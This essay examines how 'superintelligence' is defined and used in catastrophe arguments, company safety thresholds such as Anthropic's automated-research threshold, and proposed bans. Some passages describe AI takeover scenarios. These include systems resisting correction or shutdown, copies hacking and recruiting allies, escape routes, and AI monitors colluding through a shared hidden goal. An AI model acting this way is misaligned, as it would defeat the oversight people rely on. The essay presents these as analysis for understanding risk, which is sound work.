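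Perhaps the best reason to call current AI systems superintelligent is that human experts also have odd weaknesses. People would still call a brilliant physicist a genius if she couldn't recognise faces. Similarly, a system's trouble with neon signs may seem irrelevant if it can find flaws in the world's most important software. But the comparison better supports calling current systems geniuses in certain fields than calling them superintelligent, because people call someone a genius for ability in one field, while most definitions of superintelligence require breadth.

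Many people who take superintelligence seriously think it is still in the future. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reports that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year. Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes what he calls the "superintelligence perspective", a view common among people who work on AI safety. They expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years and then quickly lead to systems far more capable than the most capable humans at virtually every cognitive task. People who hold this view have no reason to play down what AI can do, so their belief that superintelligence isn't here yet is some evidence that current AI doesn't qualify.

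Critics can also point out how much people still do. In its September report on research acceleration, OpenAI said it had achieved its goal of an automated research intern, which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. People still set the company's research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. Alpöge says he found his proof while working with Claude. Unless we know what each of them contributed, the proof is better evidence of what a mathematician and an AI system can do together than of what the system can do alone. That distinction is important for definitions that compare a system with unaided people, though it hardly matters to someone worried about what people might do with the system.

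Reliability is another reason for doubt. A system that gets each step right 97% of the time and never notices its mistakes will finish a 100-step job without an error in only about one of 20 attempts. Mathematics written in Lean avoids this problem because Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, and the system can try again. Nothing checks every step of a business plan or a diplomatic negotiation in the same way. That may help explain why a system can contribute to a valid proof of 17 million lines and yet be unreliable at much shorter tasks. It also suggests caution in treating success in mathematics as a sign of what AI can do elsewhere.

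Higher intelligence doesn't always make a model more useful, either. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197* (2026), says that GPT-6.2 Astra "has the intelligence, but took steps back on many forms of usefulness", and he still uses Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes. This is one user's opinion, but it illustrates that the general factor is a tendency with exceptions.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, thinks that people disagree about how intelligent AI is largely because they use one word for different things. Geoffrey Hinton judges language models by their behaviour and says they are intelligent. Yann LeCun stresses that they plan and reason badly, and has said they are not as smart as a house cat. Nguyen suggests that such debates would be more precise if each facet of intelligence had its own name. Separate names would also clarify disputes like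 the one between the two researchers who agree on every test result but not on whether the system is superintelligent.

Even with separate names, people would still disagree about how soon the remaining weaknesses will disappear and which of them matter. Nguyen also notes that people's idea of what counts as intelligence has shifted as AI has mastered tasks that used to be hard. If next year's models count mugs perfectly, anyone who now cites such mistakes as proof that AI isn't superintelligent will have to call it superintelligent or find another weakness. It will be easier to tell whether they have changed their standard if they say in advance which abilities a superintelligence must have.

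## What the term does in arguments about catastrophe

People argue about whether a system is superintelligent mainly because of what they think would follow. In the best-known arguments about AI, superintelligence could lead to humans permanently losing control of the future or dying out.

### The argument in steps

Bostrom made the argument in his 2014 book, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave a blunter version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Both versions fit roughly into four premises:

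1. Unless people prevent it, someone will build a superintelligence.
2. A superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead in power large enough to allow complete world domination.
3. A superintelligence's goals would probably conflict with ours.
4. A system with such goals would take the advantage if it could, and use it at our expense.

If all four are true, building a superintelligence would probably lead to catastrophe. Bostrom was fairly cautious, calling existential catastrophe "a plausible default outcome". Yudkowsky and Soares think that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone will die.

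Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, summarise the usual support for these premises. They cite Good's intelligence explosion and the difficulty of saying exactly what we want from an AI system, a problem King Midas had when his food turned to gold. People might then need to correct the system, and it might resist for the self-protective reasons Bostrom gave. The system could do harm without hating anyone. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with engineers who flood an anthill to build a hydroelectric scheme.

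"Superintelligence" appears in the first three premises, and the argument works only if the word means the same thing in each. Someone might accept the premise about building superintelligence because AI keeps solving famous mathematical problems, and the premise about its power because they imagine an invincible machine. The two premises would then be about different systems, and the conclusion would not follow for either.

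### Barring the word

*Verbal Disputes* (Chalmers, 2011) describes a way to find out how much of a dispute is about words. In the method of elimination, the two sides stop using the disputed word and try to state their disagreement without it. If nothing is left to disagree about, the dispute was verbal, but if they still disagree about part of the original dispute, at least that part was real.

A standard example comes from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. Has the man gone round the squirrel? He has been north, east, south and west of it, but he has never been behind it. Once people have said this, they have nothing left to argue about. Yudkowsky recommended much the same method in *Taboo Your Words* (2008), named after the party game in which players describe a word without saying it.

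The method gives different results for the catastrophe argument depending on what replaces "superintelligence". If the replacement is "a system far better than the best people at virtually every cognitive task", the premise about building it becomes a prediction that AI will keep improving until it has few weaknesses left, and rising test scores are relevant evidence. But the premise that anything so good at cognitive tasks could take over the world now needs support, because there is no precedent for anyone doing so by being good at tests.

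Another option is to define superintelligence as "a system that could defeat all of humanity combined". The premise about power is then true by definition, but the premise about building becomes the claim that someone will build a system able to defeat humanity. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis is much weaker evidence for that claim than for steady progress on cognitive tasks. The new definition moves the difficult step from the premise about power to the premise about building without making it easier.

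An online discussion about Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, shows how the two readings get mixed up. *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence* argues that his published views don't fit with expecting one. A commenter replied that Amodei might well believe in superintelligence but prefer not to use it to reshape society rapidly. The post's author thought this was "indistinguishable from 'not believing in superintelligence'", because they took superintelligence to bring enormous power to change the world. Another participant asked how much of the difference was about how intelligent a system could become, and how much was about how strongly the world would resist change. Both questions can be asked without the word "superintelligence", and two people who agree on the first could still disagree on the second.

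Some evidence suggests that most of the wider dispute would remain after applying the method of elimination. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract arguments about AI from interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast and identify the root disagreements between optimists and pessimists. On existential risk, 40.1% of these were about what causes what, 25.7% were about forecasts, 19.0% were about current facts and 11.1% were about values, leaving about 4% for definitions. For instance, Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up.

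The 4% figure may be too low. Speakers left about 40% of their definitions unstated, and the method detects incompatible claims about the same proposition. If one guest says that people could control a superintelligence and another says they couldn't, the software might record a disagreement about causes when the guests have different systems in mind. Still, LeCun and Yampolskiy's disagreement about speed is easy to state without the word "superintelligence", so it would remain if they agreed on a definition.

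### Defining superintelligence by power

*Superintelligence FAQ* defines a superintelligence as a mind much more intelligent than any human, then reports that Shane Legg expects one to be "something approaching absolute power". A reader could easily mistake Legg's prediction for part of the definition.

Some definitions of intelligence make power part of its meaning. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel once defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) recounts that someone pointed out this would make Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel added that Stalin would have been the most intelligent person who ever lived. The Legg-Hutter score has similar wording but mostly avoids this problem because it tests every agent in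 the same environments, so Stalin's command of the Red Army would not raise his score.

If superintelligence is defined by power, then whether a system is superintelligent depends, oddly, on the world around it. Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, points out that Stalin's brain could not have killed a million people in 1937 and 1938 if it had been in Switzerland. Similarly, a system might be able to defeat humanity while power stations have poor computer security, then lose that ability after engineers improve the security, even though nobody has changed the system.

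That objection isn't decisive. Ecologists call rabbits invasive in Australia but not in Spain, and the concept is useful because it concerns the damage a species does in a particular place. But testing for this kind of superintelligence would require examining the world's defences as well as the AI system, and testers couldn't settle a doubtful case by letting the system try to take control. A definition based on power does well on continuity, because people fear losing control, but badly on precision.

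Patel thinks that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, but having many engineers like him helped Britain build an empire. Patel therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in the usual capitalist ways, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone. A reader replied that thousands of nearly identical copies of an AI system could pursue a shared goal together. This is a good objection, because the copies would be more like a country of people working together than a lone inventor. They might still need outsiders to supply electricity and chips, but they wouldn't need to gain authority or trust to get one another's help.

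The economist Glen Weyl has a different reason to doubt that superintelligence brings world domination. According to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), he thinks corporations, democracies, religions and cultures are already forms of superintelligence. If he is right, the world has contained many superintelligences for centuries and none of them has taken it over. But these institutions consist of people and limit one another's power, so their record is weak evidence about a single AI system that doesn't need staff or voters.

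### Separating capability from power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have probably made the best-known case for breaking the concept into parts. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their complaint that the "slippery concepts" of intelligence and superintelligence have made it harder to reason clearly about advanced AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they replace intelligence with capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is the ability to change its environment. A highly capable system could have little power if nobody has given it access to anything important.

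Narayanan and Kapoor explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't overcome them by improving its own design. If a system writes better software for a hospital, the hospital still has to buy it, train its staff and change its procedures. Narayanan and Kapoor expect benefits and risks to arise when people deploy AI, which gives people many chances to intervene. They call superintelligence "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined".

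"AI as Normal Technology" bases its case that superintelligence is impossible on what AI is compared with. It denies that biology fixes human ability, because people keep getting better at things by using tools, including AI. It therefore compares AI systems with trained teams that have tools of their own, and expects few real tasks on which AI would be as far ahead as it is in chess. As two tests of this view, it predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform such teams at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

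The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid progress, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It expects AI to start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, and the resulting systems to make every "well it can't possibly do this" calculation moot. One of its writers, Scott Alexander, objected that people evolved on the savannah, where nothing rewarded the best possible forecasts, so there is no reason to think human forecasting is close to its limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that he had assumed the biological view of human ability that they reject. Both sides could be right, since trained teams with computers may be close to the limit even if unaided people are not.

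Later evidence on persuasion counts against Narayanan and Kapoor. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), which Rendall and colleagues cite, reports that AI beat debate champions and raised nearly three times as much in real donations as professional canvassers. This isn't quite the test Narayanan and Kapoor proposed, because a donor may be glad to have given. But the result makes it harder to believe that AI will gain only a small advantage over people in persuasion.

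Comparing AI with people who use AI also assumes that the AI systems will do what their users want. If a company relies on a hundred AI systems to watch one that might be dangerous, and all of them share the same hidden goal, the company has much less help than it thinks. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can control AI without first aligning it, and that this doesn't seem especially hard. Someone who thinks it is very hard can still use their distinction between capability and power, but would say that capable systems will soon have power too, because businesses and governments are in a hurry to give it to them.

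Even great power doesn't guarantee a catastrophe. Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, models a system that cares nothing for people and wants their zinc to make paperclips. It can buy the zinc or steal it, and buying is the better choice if people can punish theft severely enough. If they can't, but can move to territory that a rival system controls, it has reason to steal less so that they stay. If they can't leave either, a patient system still has reason to leave them enough to keep producing, like a dictator who expects to rule for decades. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires a short-sighted system and people who can neither punish it nor escape it.

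The model assumes that the system needs what people produce. If machines could produce more zinc with the same land and energy, a patient system would have good reason to replace the miners. The result also isn't very comforting, since many people would consider life under a rational dictator a catastrophe. But Thompson shows that the fourth premise needs an argument about what the system would gain, even if everyone grants that the system would have overwhelming power.

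### Efficiency relative to humans

Yudkowsky has proposed a concept that partly connects performance with power. He calls an AI system efficient relative to humans in some domain if people can't predict its mistakes there. If it makes estimates, people can't tell in advance whether the estimates will be too high or too low. If it chooses actions, people can't find one that would serve its goals better than the one it takes.

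Share prices are a familiar comparison. They are often wrong, but an ordinary investor usually can't tell in which direction. If a share were obviously going to rise, other people would already have bought it. Likewise, an amateur who sees Stockfish make an odd-looking move should conclude that the move is good, even if they can't see why.

Suppose a system is trying to gain power, and a person can describe a plan that would give it a 60% chance of succeeding. An efficient system must have a plan at least as good, because otherwise that person could improve on its choice. Every workable plan that people can think of therefore sets a minimum for the system's chances. Someone who argues for catastrophe from efficiency needs to give only one plan that people can understand and assess, and doesn't have to assume the system has godlike abilities.

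An efficient system can choose the best available plan and still fail if none of the plans are good. In chess, a competent player with a king and queen will beat Stockfish when Stockfish has only a king, even though the player couldn't suggest a better move for Stockfish than the one it chooses. We therefore can't rely on an efficient system to make foolish mistakes, such as threatening its developers before it has copied itself, but its efficiency doesn't mean that it would win.

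Efficiency is a more precise concept than most when it is used to rule systems out. A single kind of mistake that people can predict is enough to show that a system isn't efficient in a domain, so the trouble current models have with counting mugs rules out efficiency in visual perception. Showing that a system is efficient across virtually all domains is much harder, because nobody could search everywhere for mistakes. The concept also helps with Weyl's examples, corporations and democracies. Outsiders often notice when one is about to do something foolish, so these institutions aren't efficient relative to people, even if they can do things that no person can.

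### "It would find a way"

Many arguments about superintelligence infer from the definition that the system would succeed, without looking for a plan it could use. Swoboda and colleagues argue this way when they reply to people who think humanity would have several chances to stop a dangerous system. Critics had argued that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy and chips, and that people could switch it off. Swoboda and colleagues answer that Bostrom's definition covers planning and persuasion, and conclude that a superintelligence "thus is likely to find ways to acquire resources without human assistance". They add that it could hack into military networks and would prepare for attempts to shut it down.

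The conclusion after "thus" does not follow, because a system can be far better than people at something and still not be good enough to succeed. It might forecast the weather much more accurately than any meteorologist and be unable to predict whether it will rain on a particular day next year. The plan could also require an ability the system lacks, since Bostrom's definition allows a few weaknesses.

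*The Power of Intelligence* presents a useful way to study what intelligence can't do, which is to consider a superintelligence whose cognitive ability, memory and computing power are limited only by the laws of physics. If that system couldn't do something, no weaker system could.

Missing data would limit such a system in some tasks. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days. Measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely would extend useful forecasts by about 20 days, because the errors could double about ten more times before reaching the same size. Another 20 days would require measurements a million times more precise than the original ones. Better reasoning could help the system get more out of the measurements it has, but it couldn't supply the missing ones.

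Experiments also take time. Yudkowsky once wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. That may be right, but three frames of an apple would fit many theories, so it would need more evidence to know whether the hypothesis was true. To test whether a drug prevents dementia over 20 years, a system might find a shortcut, or it might have to wait.

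Sotos adds that some plans need things that don't exist yet. If a plan requires a radio transmitter every 1,000 feet around the world, somebody has to make the transmitters, however brilliant the plan. A system might therefore become superintelligent well before it becomes invulnerable, and until then people could still stop it. Swoboda and colleagues may be right that the system would foresee attempts to shut it down, but it could foresee an attempt without having had time to prepare for it.

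These limits rule out some plans but fall far short of ruling out all of them. Some of the steps that Swoboda and colleagues infer from the definition also have better support than the definition itself. AI has already found nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, and it has beaten professional canvassers at raising money. Their suggestion that a superintelligence could make money by predicting financial markets is less certain, since other traders would have AI too. Someone who checks the evidence for each step can be confident about the hacking and doubtful about the trading, but relying on the word "superintelligence" means accepting or rejecting both together.

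### Threat models without the word

Several accounts of how AI could cause a catastrophe don't require a superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues distinguish two main routes to human extinction. One involves AI with goals of its own, and the other is accident or misuse, such as terrorists using AI to develop a biological weapon.

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, who has directed large grants for AI safety research, described a takeover by AI systems of roughly human ability. He argued that the computing power needed to train the first such system would be enough to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. Those copies could earn money, do research, break into computers and recruit human allies. He thought that if they all worked against us, they could win even if none of them were smarter than a talented person.

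The size of this population depends on how much computing power each copy needs. If each one needed a hundred times more than Karnofsky assumed, there would be several million of them, which is closer to a large army than to a rival civilisation. His argument still needs the premise that the copies share a goal that conflicts with ours, but it doesn't need any claim about minds beyond our understanding. Someone could still call the copies a collective superintelligence, in Bostrom's sense, but the term would add nothing to Karnofsky's account.

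*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a threat in which no AI system has to seize power. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI replaces people in these roles, institutions will have less reason to care what people want. For example, a state that gets its revenue from automated industry could become like one that lives on oil and can ignore its citizens. People might lose influence through a series of reasonable decisions, without being able to point to a moment when AI took over.

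This threat only requires AI to be good enough and cheap enough to replace most people, not better than the best people at anything. A developer who watched for superintelligence could therefore miss it. But the threat also requires most institutions to drift in the same direction and people to fail to reverse the trend while they still can, and it is hard to say how likely that is.

Sotos goes furthest in dismissing superintelligence. He separates a central system, which thinks, from the peripheral systems it uses to affect the world, such as weapons or laboratories. A central system with no peripherals can't hurt anyone, and an asteroid can destroy civilisation without any intelligence. He worries most about malicious people using biotechnology with the help of "savant" software, his name for programs that greatly exceed humans in only one or a few domains. Malicious users wouldn't have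 to wait for a superintelligence.

He supports this with a simple model. Suppose N people can each end civilisation, and each has a probability P of doing so in any given year. The time by which civilisation has a 50% chance of having ended is

T = ln(0.5) / (N ln(1 − P))

With 3,000 such people and a probability of one in a million each, T is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence as dangerous as one of them raises N to 3,001 and shortens T by 28 days. If there were already 30,000 such people, adding it would shorten T by less than seven hours.

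Most people who worry about superintelligence would reject the assumption that it is as dangerous as one molecular biologist. Sotos also considers a superintelligence with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year, which he treats as equivalent to adding 50,000 people. In the example with 3,000 people, that would reduce T from 231 years to about 13. He replies that a world with 50,000 people who can end civilisation is more likely than software that wants to kill everyone, and will arrive sooner. The formula doesn't support this forecast.

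Sotos also says that savant software for biology must come before superintelligence, because a superintelligence has to be good at biology. That doesn't follow, because a general system might become extremely good at biology and many other things at about the same time, without an earlier program that was good only at biology. His advice to secure laboratories and power grids is sound either way, since it would protect people from human criminals and leave a hostile AI with fewer weapons.

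### What the general term adds

Bostrom listed several abilities that would matter most, such as hacking and social manipulation. But a list of separate abilities can make a general system look less dangerous than it is, because a general system can try another approach when one fails. Suppose a narrow hacking program has a 10% chance of escaping from its developer's computers. If a system could also try persuasion, bribery and two other methods, each with an independent 10% chance of working, its chance of escaping would be about 41%. The methods might not be independent, since one good safeguard could block several of them. Still, a term for broad ability draws attention to a danger that people could miss if they test each ability separately.

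A list also can't include abilities that nobody has thought of. Rendall and colleagues say that people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. Gorillas might have worried about strength and speed, but would hardly have thought of rifles or logging companies. Even Sotos allows for this. In his chart of threats to civilisation, "New Inventions" is the only entry that first appears with a malevolent superintelligence. Securing today's laboratories and weapons might not help against a device nobody has invented yet.

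The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can constructively define something that, by hypothesis, we can't currently conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. This is a good answer to anyone who dismisses the danger, but it doesn't solve Fearon's problem with the definition, because no one can test for "abilities we can't imagine."

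People can take precautions against a danger they don't understand. Medieval ports quarantined ships centuries before anyone knew what caused plague. They needed only a rough idea of which ships were risky, such as those from infected cities. An AI developer could similarly restrict a new system's access to the internet because it is much more capable overall than earlier ones, without knowing which new abilities it has. This precaution has some support, because systems that score higher on one benchmark tend to score higher on others. The developer needs a measure of general capability and a policy for systems that exceed anything tested before, but doesn't need to decide whether the system is superintelligent.

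## What the term does in safety testing and law

Safety testers and lawmakers both need to identify the AI systems that call for special precautions. The leading AI companies base their safety rules on specific abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Campaigners and some members of Congress want to ban superintelligence itself. If they succeed, whether someone goes to prison could depend on the definition of the term.

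### Thresholds in company frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework explaining which dangers they test for and how they will respond. These frameworks use capability thresholds, which are stated levels of one specific ability that trigger tests, safeguards or limits. None of them uses superintelligence as a trigger.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A system reaches the lower one if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Testers commonly give volunteers a harmless stand-in for part of the job, let half of them use the model, and compare how far each half gets. A system reaches the higher threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapon, if a well-funded team could use it in place of a world-leading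 specialist, of whom there may be only a few hundred. This is much harder to test with volunteers. Anthropic admits that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a system has crossed a threshold, so it asks developers for a strong argument that their safeguards are adequate.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also starts from threat models and sets thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* explains that a model rated "High" for cyberattacks needs security controls and safeguards against misuse, but that the 2025 version didn't specify what should happen at the next level, "Critical". This soon became a practical question when OpenAI tested a model newer than GPT-5.6 Sol, consulted experts and announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". This standard is cautious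 because a company may be unable to rule out an ability that nobody has seen a model use. But two companies with the same test results could reach different conclusions if one needs less evidence to rule the ability out.

Companies also disagree about which abilities belong on the list. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework has a threshold for harmful manipulation, which a model reaches if it can substantially and systematically change what people believe and do in high-stakes situations. Testers can, for example, have people discuss an investment with a model and compare their later choices with those of people who only read about it. OpenAI's first framework had a similar threshold for content "strong enough to convince almost anyone to take action" on a belief contrary to their own interests. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the company stopped tracking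 persuasion in 2025 because persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm, an argument he found "entirely unpersuasive". The finding that AI can raise more money than professional canvassers is therefore directly relevant to Google DeepMind's thresholds but not to OpenAI's.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with EU law, covers much the same ground as the companies' own frameworks. It names four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and people losing control of a model. Many people fear that superintelligence would lead to the last of these, but the code describes it by whether people can still direct, change or shut down a model, not by how intelligent the model is. Companies have to set their own thresholds for each danger. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*,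 company frameworks of this kind served as a foundation for the rules in the EU, California and New York. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices fit the European code and California's law.

### Automated AI research, from definition to consequence

Of these thresholds, the one for automated AI research is most closely connected to superintelligence, because Good's intelligence explosion begins when machines take over the design of better machines. Anthropic's version shows that a threshold can require a lot of judgment even when its definition contains numbers.

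A company could reach Anthropic's threshold in two ways. One is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, meaning that progress is at least twice as fast as it would be without much help from AI, and that automation plausibly explains much of the increase.

To explain what "twice as fast" means, Anthropic imagines a normal year in which developers use three times as much computing power as the year before and methods that are three times as efficient. Together these are worth a ninefold increase in computing power. Two such years would be worth an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), so progress has doubled if developers achieve that in one year. Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily be enough, since they might still have to wait for their experiments to finish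 running.

Applying this definition requires a baseline. Suppose progress ran at 1 unit a year until 2024, 1.5 in 2025 and 2.4 in 2026. The 2026 rate is 2.4 times the 2024 rate but only 1.6 times the 2025 rate. Anthropic's baseline is the fastest extended period in which AI did not contribute significantly to research, so whether progress has doubled depends on whether AI was already contributing significantly in 2025. People could disagree about that even if they agreed on every measurement of progress.

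Anthropic (2026) revised the definition in April after readers found it unclear. In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported its conclusions about automated research. Part of the evidence was a survey of staff about how they used the models. METR objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, and noted that people find it hard to answer such surveys accurately.

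The next report, in August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR, which had seen a private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's figures. If a normal year brings a ninefold increase, a year accelerated by a factor of 1.97 brings about a 76-fold increase and one accelerated by a factor of 2 brings an 81-fold increase. No measurement of AI progress is accurate enough to tell those apart. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

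METR then looked at more recent data, and its central estimate was that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from about 1.3 to 3 times (reported in Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). On the same assumption about a normal year, that range runs from a 17-fold to a 729-fold increase. Outsiders can't do much to narrow that range. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could have helped other developers speed up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read that version and thought that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

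In a document for investors on 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner quotes its explanation that the decision rested on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The day before, the company had published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it concluded with some uncertainty that this model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are consistent because the definition allows Anthropic to count acceleration that it expects but hasn't yet observed. There is a good reason to allow this, because by the time test scores show that progress has sped up, the research responsible is already finished. Anthropic acknowledged to investors that it had noticed one such acceleration only afterwards. But an expectation is harder for outsiders to check than a test score, and the evidence that Anthropic removed includes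 some of the forecasts.

Once Anthropic has met the threshold, it plans to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for signs of trouble from staff or the AI systems. It also plans ambitious research on security, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and reports that at least one outside expert will review. The chief executive and a designated safety officer decide whether each risk assessment is good enough. Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, including security that could withstand the most capable governments, but says that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to delay development, if necessary, only when it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. GovAI notes that earlier versions of the policy went further and committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections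 in place in time.

OpenAI's equivalent threshold is further away. According to *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, the 2025 framework counts self-improvement as critical when new generations of models arrive five times as fast as before for several months. The post argues that about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before the threshold took effect, that nobody outside OpenAI checks the result, and that the framework doesn't define a generation. It proposes instead that development halt when METR's time horizon reaches two months, meaning AI could complete half the tasks that take a skilled person that long.

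This alternative is easier to check. Suppose the best model has a time horizon of 30 hours. If two months of work is about 350 hours, its successors would cross the two-month line by the fourth doubling, at 480 hours. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that such abilities are also becoming harder to measure. Somebody has to write two-month tasks, and skilled people have to spend two months on each one to confirm its length.

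### Rules that use the word

Anthropic's threshold is hard to apply, but researchers can at least use it to decide which evidence to debate. Laws and petitions about superintelligence usually provide less guidance.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, sets the highest bar for what it would ban. Its context note refers to AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a US Senate bill by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, sets a lower bar. Under the bill's definition, a superintelligence only has to "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks". It must also be able to work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives, and have the potential to change itself in ways that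 "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight".

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary, gives two definitions, and a system that meets either would be illegal. The first covers systems that match or exceed human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The second covers systems that can plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

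The second definition resembles one in a draft treaty published in November 2025 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. The treaty defines a superintelligence as an AI system with such superhuman cognitive abilities that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Campaigners have also promoted a ban in Britain, where a speaker quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons described superintelligent AI as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". The phrase conveys why the speaker wanted a ban, but it wouldn't help an inspector identify a data centre that housed such a system.

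| Proposal | What counts as superintelligence | What would follow | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | AI that significantly outperforms everyone at essentially every cognitive task | A ban on development until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | Petition |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | AI that at least matches people in most domains, works autonomously and might escape control by changing itself | Government tests and plans | Introduced in September 2025, not enacted |
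| Sanders and Casar | AI that at least matches people in a broad range of domains, or could disempower humanity | A permanent ban, with up to 20 years in prison | Introduced in September 2026, not enacted |
| MIRI's draft treaty | AI that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction | Limits on training and research | Proposal |

In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) judged that the Sanders bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Both bills will lapse when that Congress ends in January 2027, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

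### What a regulator could know before training

If developing superintelligence is banned, a company needs to know before it starts a project whether the ban applies. Most of these definitions describe what a finished system can do, which testers can't check before the system exists. A law against car journeys that end in a crash would have the same problem. People would support its purpose, but a driver setting off wouldn't know whether the journey was legal.

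Developers know how capable their last model was and can often forecast roughly how much better the next one will be. Under the Future of Life Institute's definition, a company whose current model still had many weaknesses could be fairly confident that a slightly larger one would be legal. But abilities are so uneven that a forecast of general improvement doesn't show when the last few weaknesses will disappear. A system might surpass everyone at hacking and AI research years before it can count coffee mugs reliably. It would be legal for all that time, because the ban covers only systems that surpass people at "essentially all" tasks. A ban with such a strict definition could prevent a great deal of harm only if it required developers to stop well before they reached that point.

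Sanders and Casar have the opposite problem. Their first definition doesn't specify which people a system has to match. If it means typical adults, a prosecutor could argue that the best current systems already qualify, since they match or exceed most people at mathematics, programming, translation and many other things. If it means the best experts in each field, the same systems might be legal. Public discussion is also unclear about whether a system has to match people or surpass them. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'* quotes a statement from Sanders's office about systems that "surpass human intelligence", a higher standard than the one in the summary. Many people would call a system that only matched humans AGI, not superintelligence. Voters who supported the bill because they feared something far more intelligent than any human might be surprised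 by how much it covered.

The definition based on disempowering humanity is closer to what they fear, but like other definitions based on power, it depends partly on the defences a system faces. A company might comply with the law one year and break it the next, without changing its system, if the government's defences got worse.

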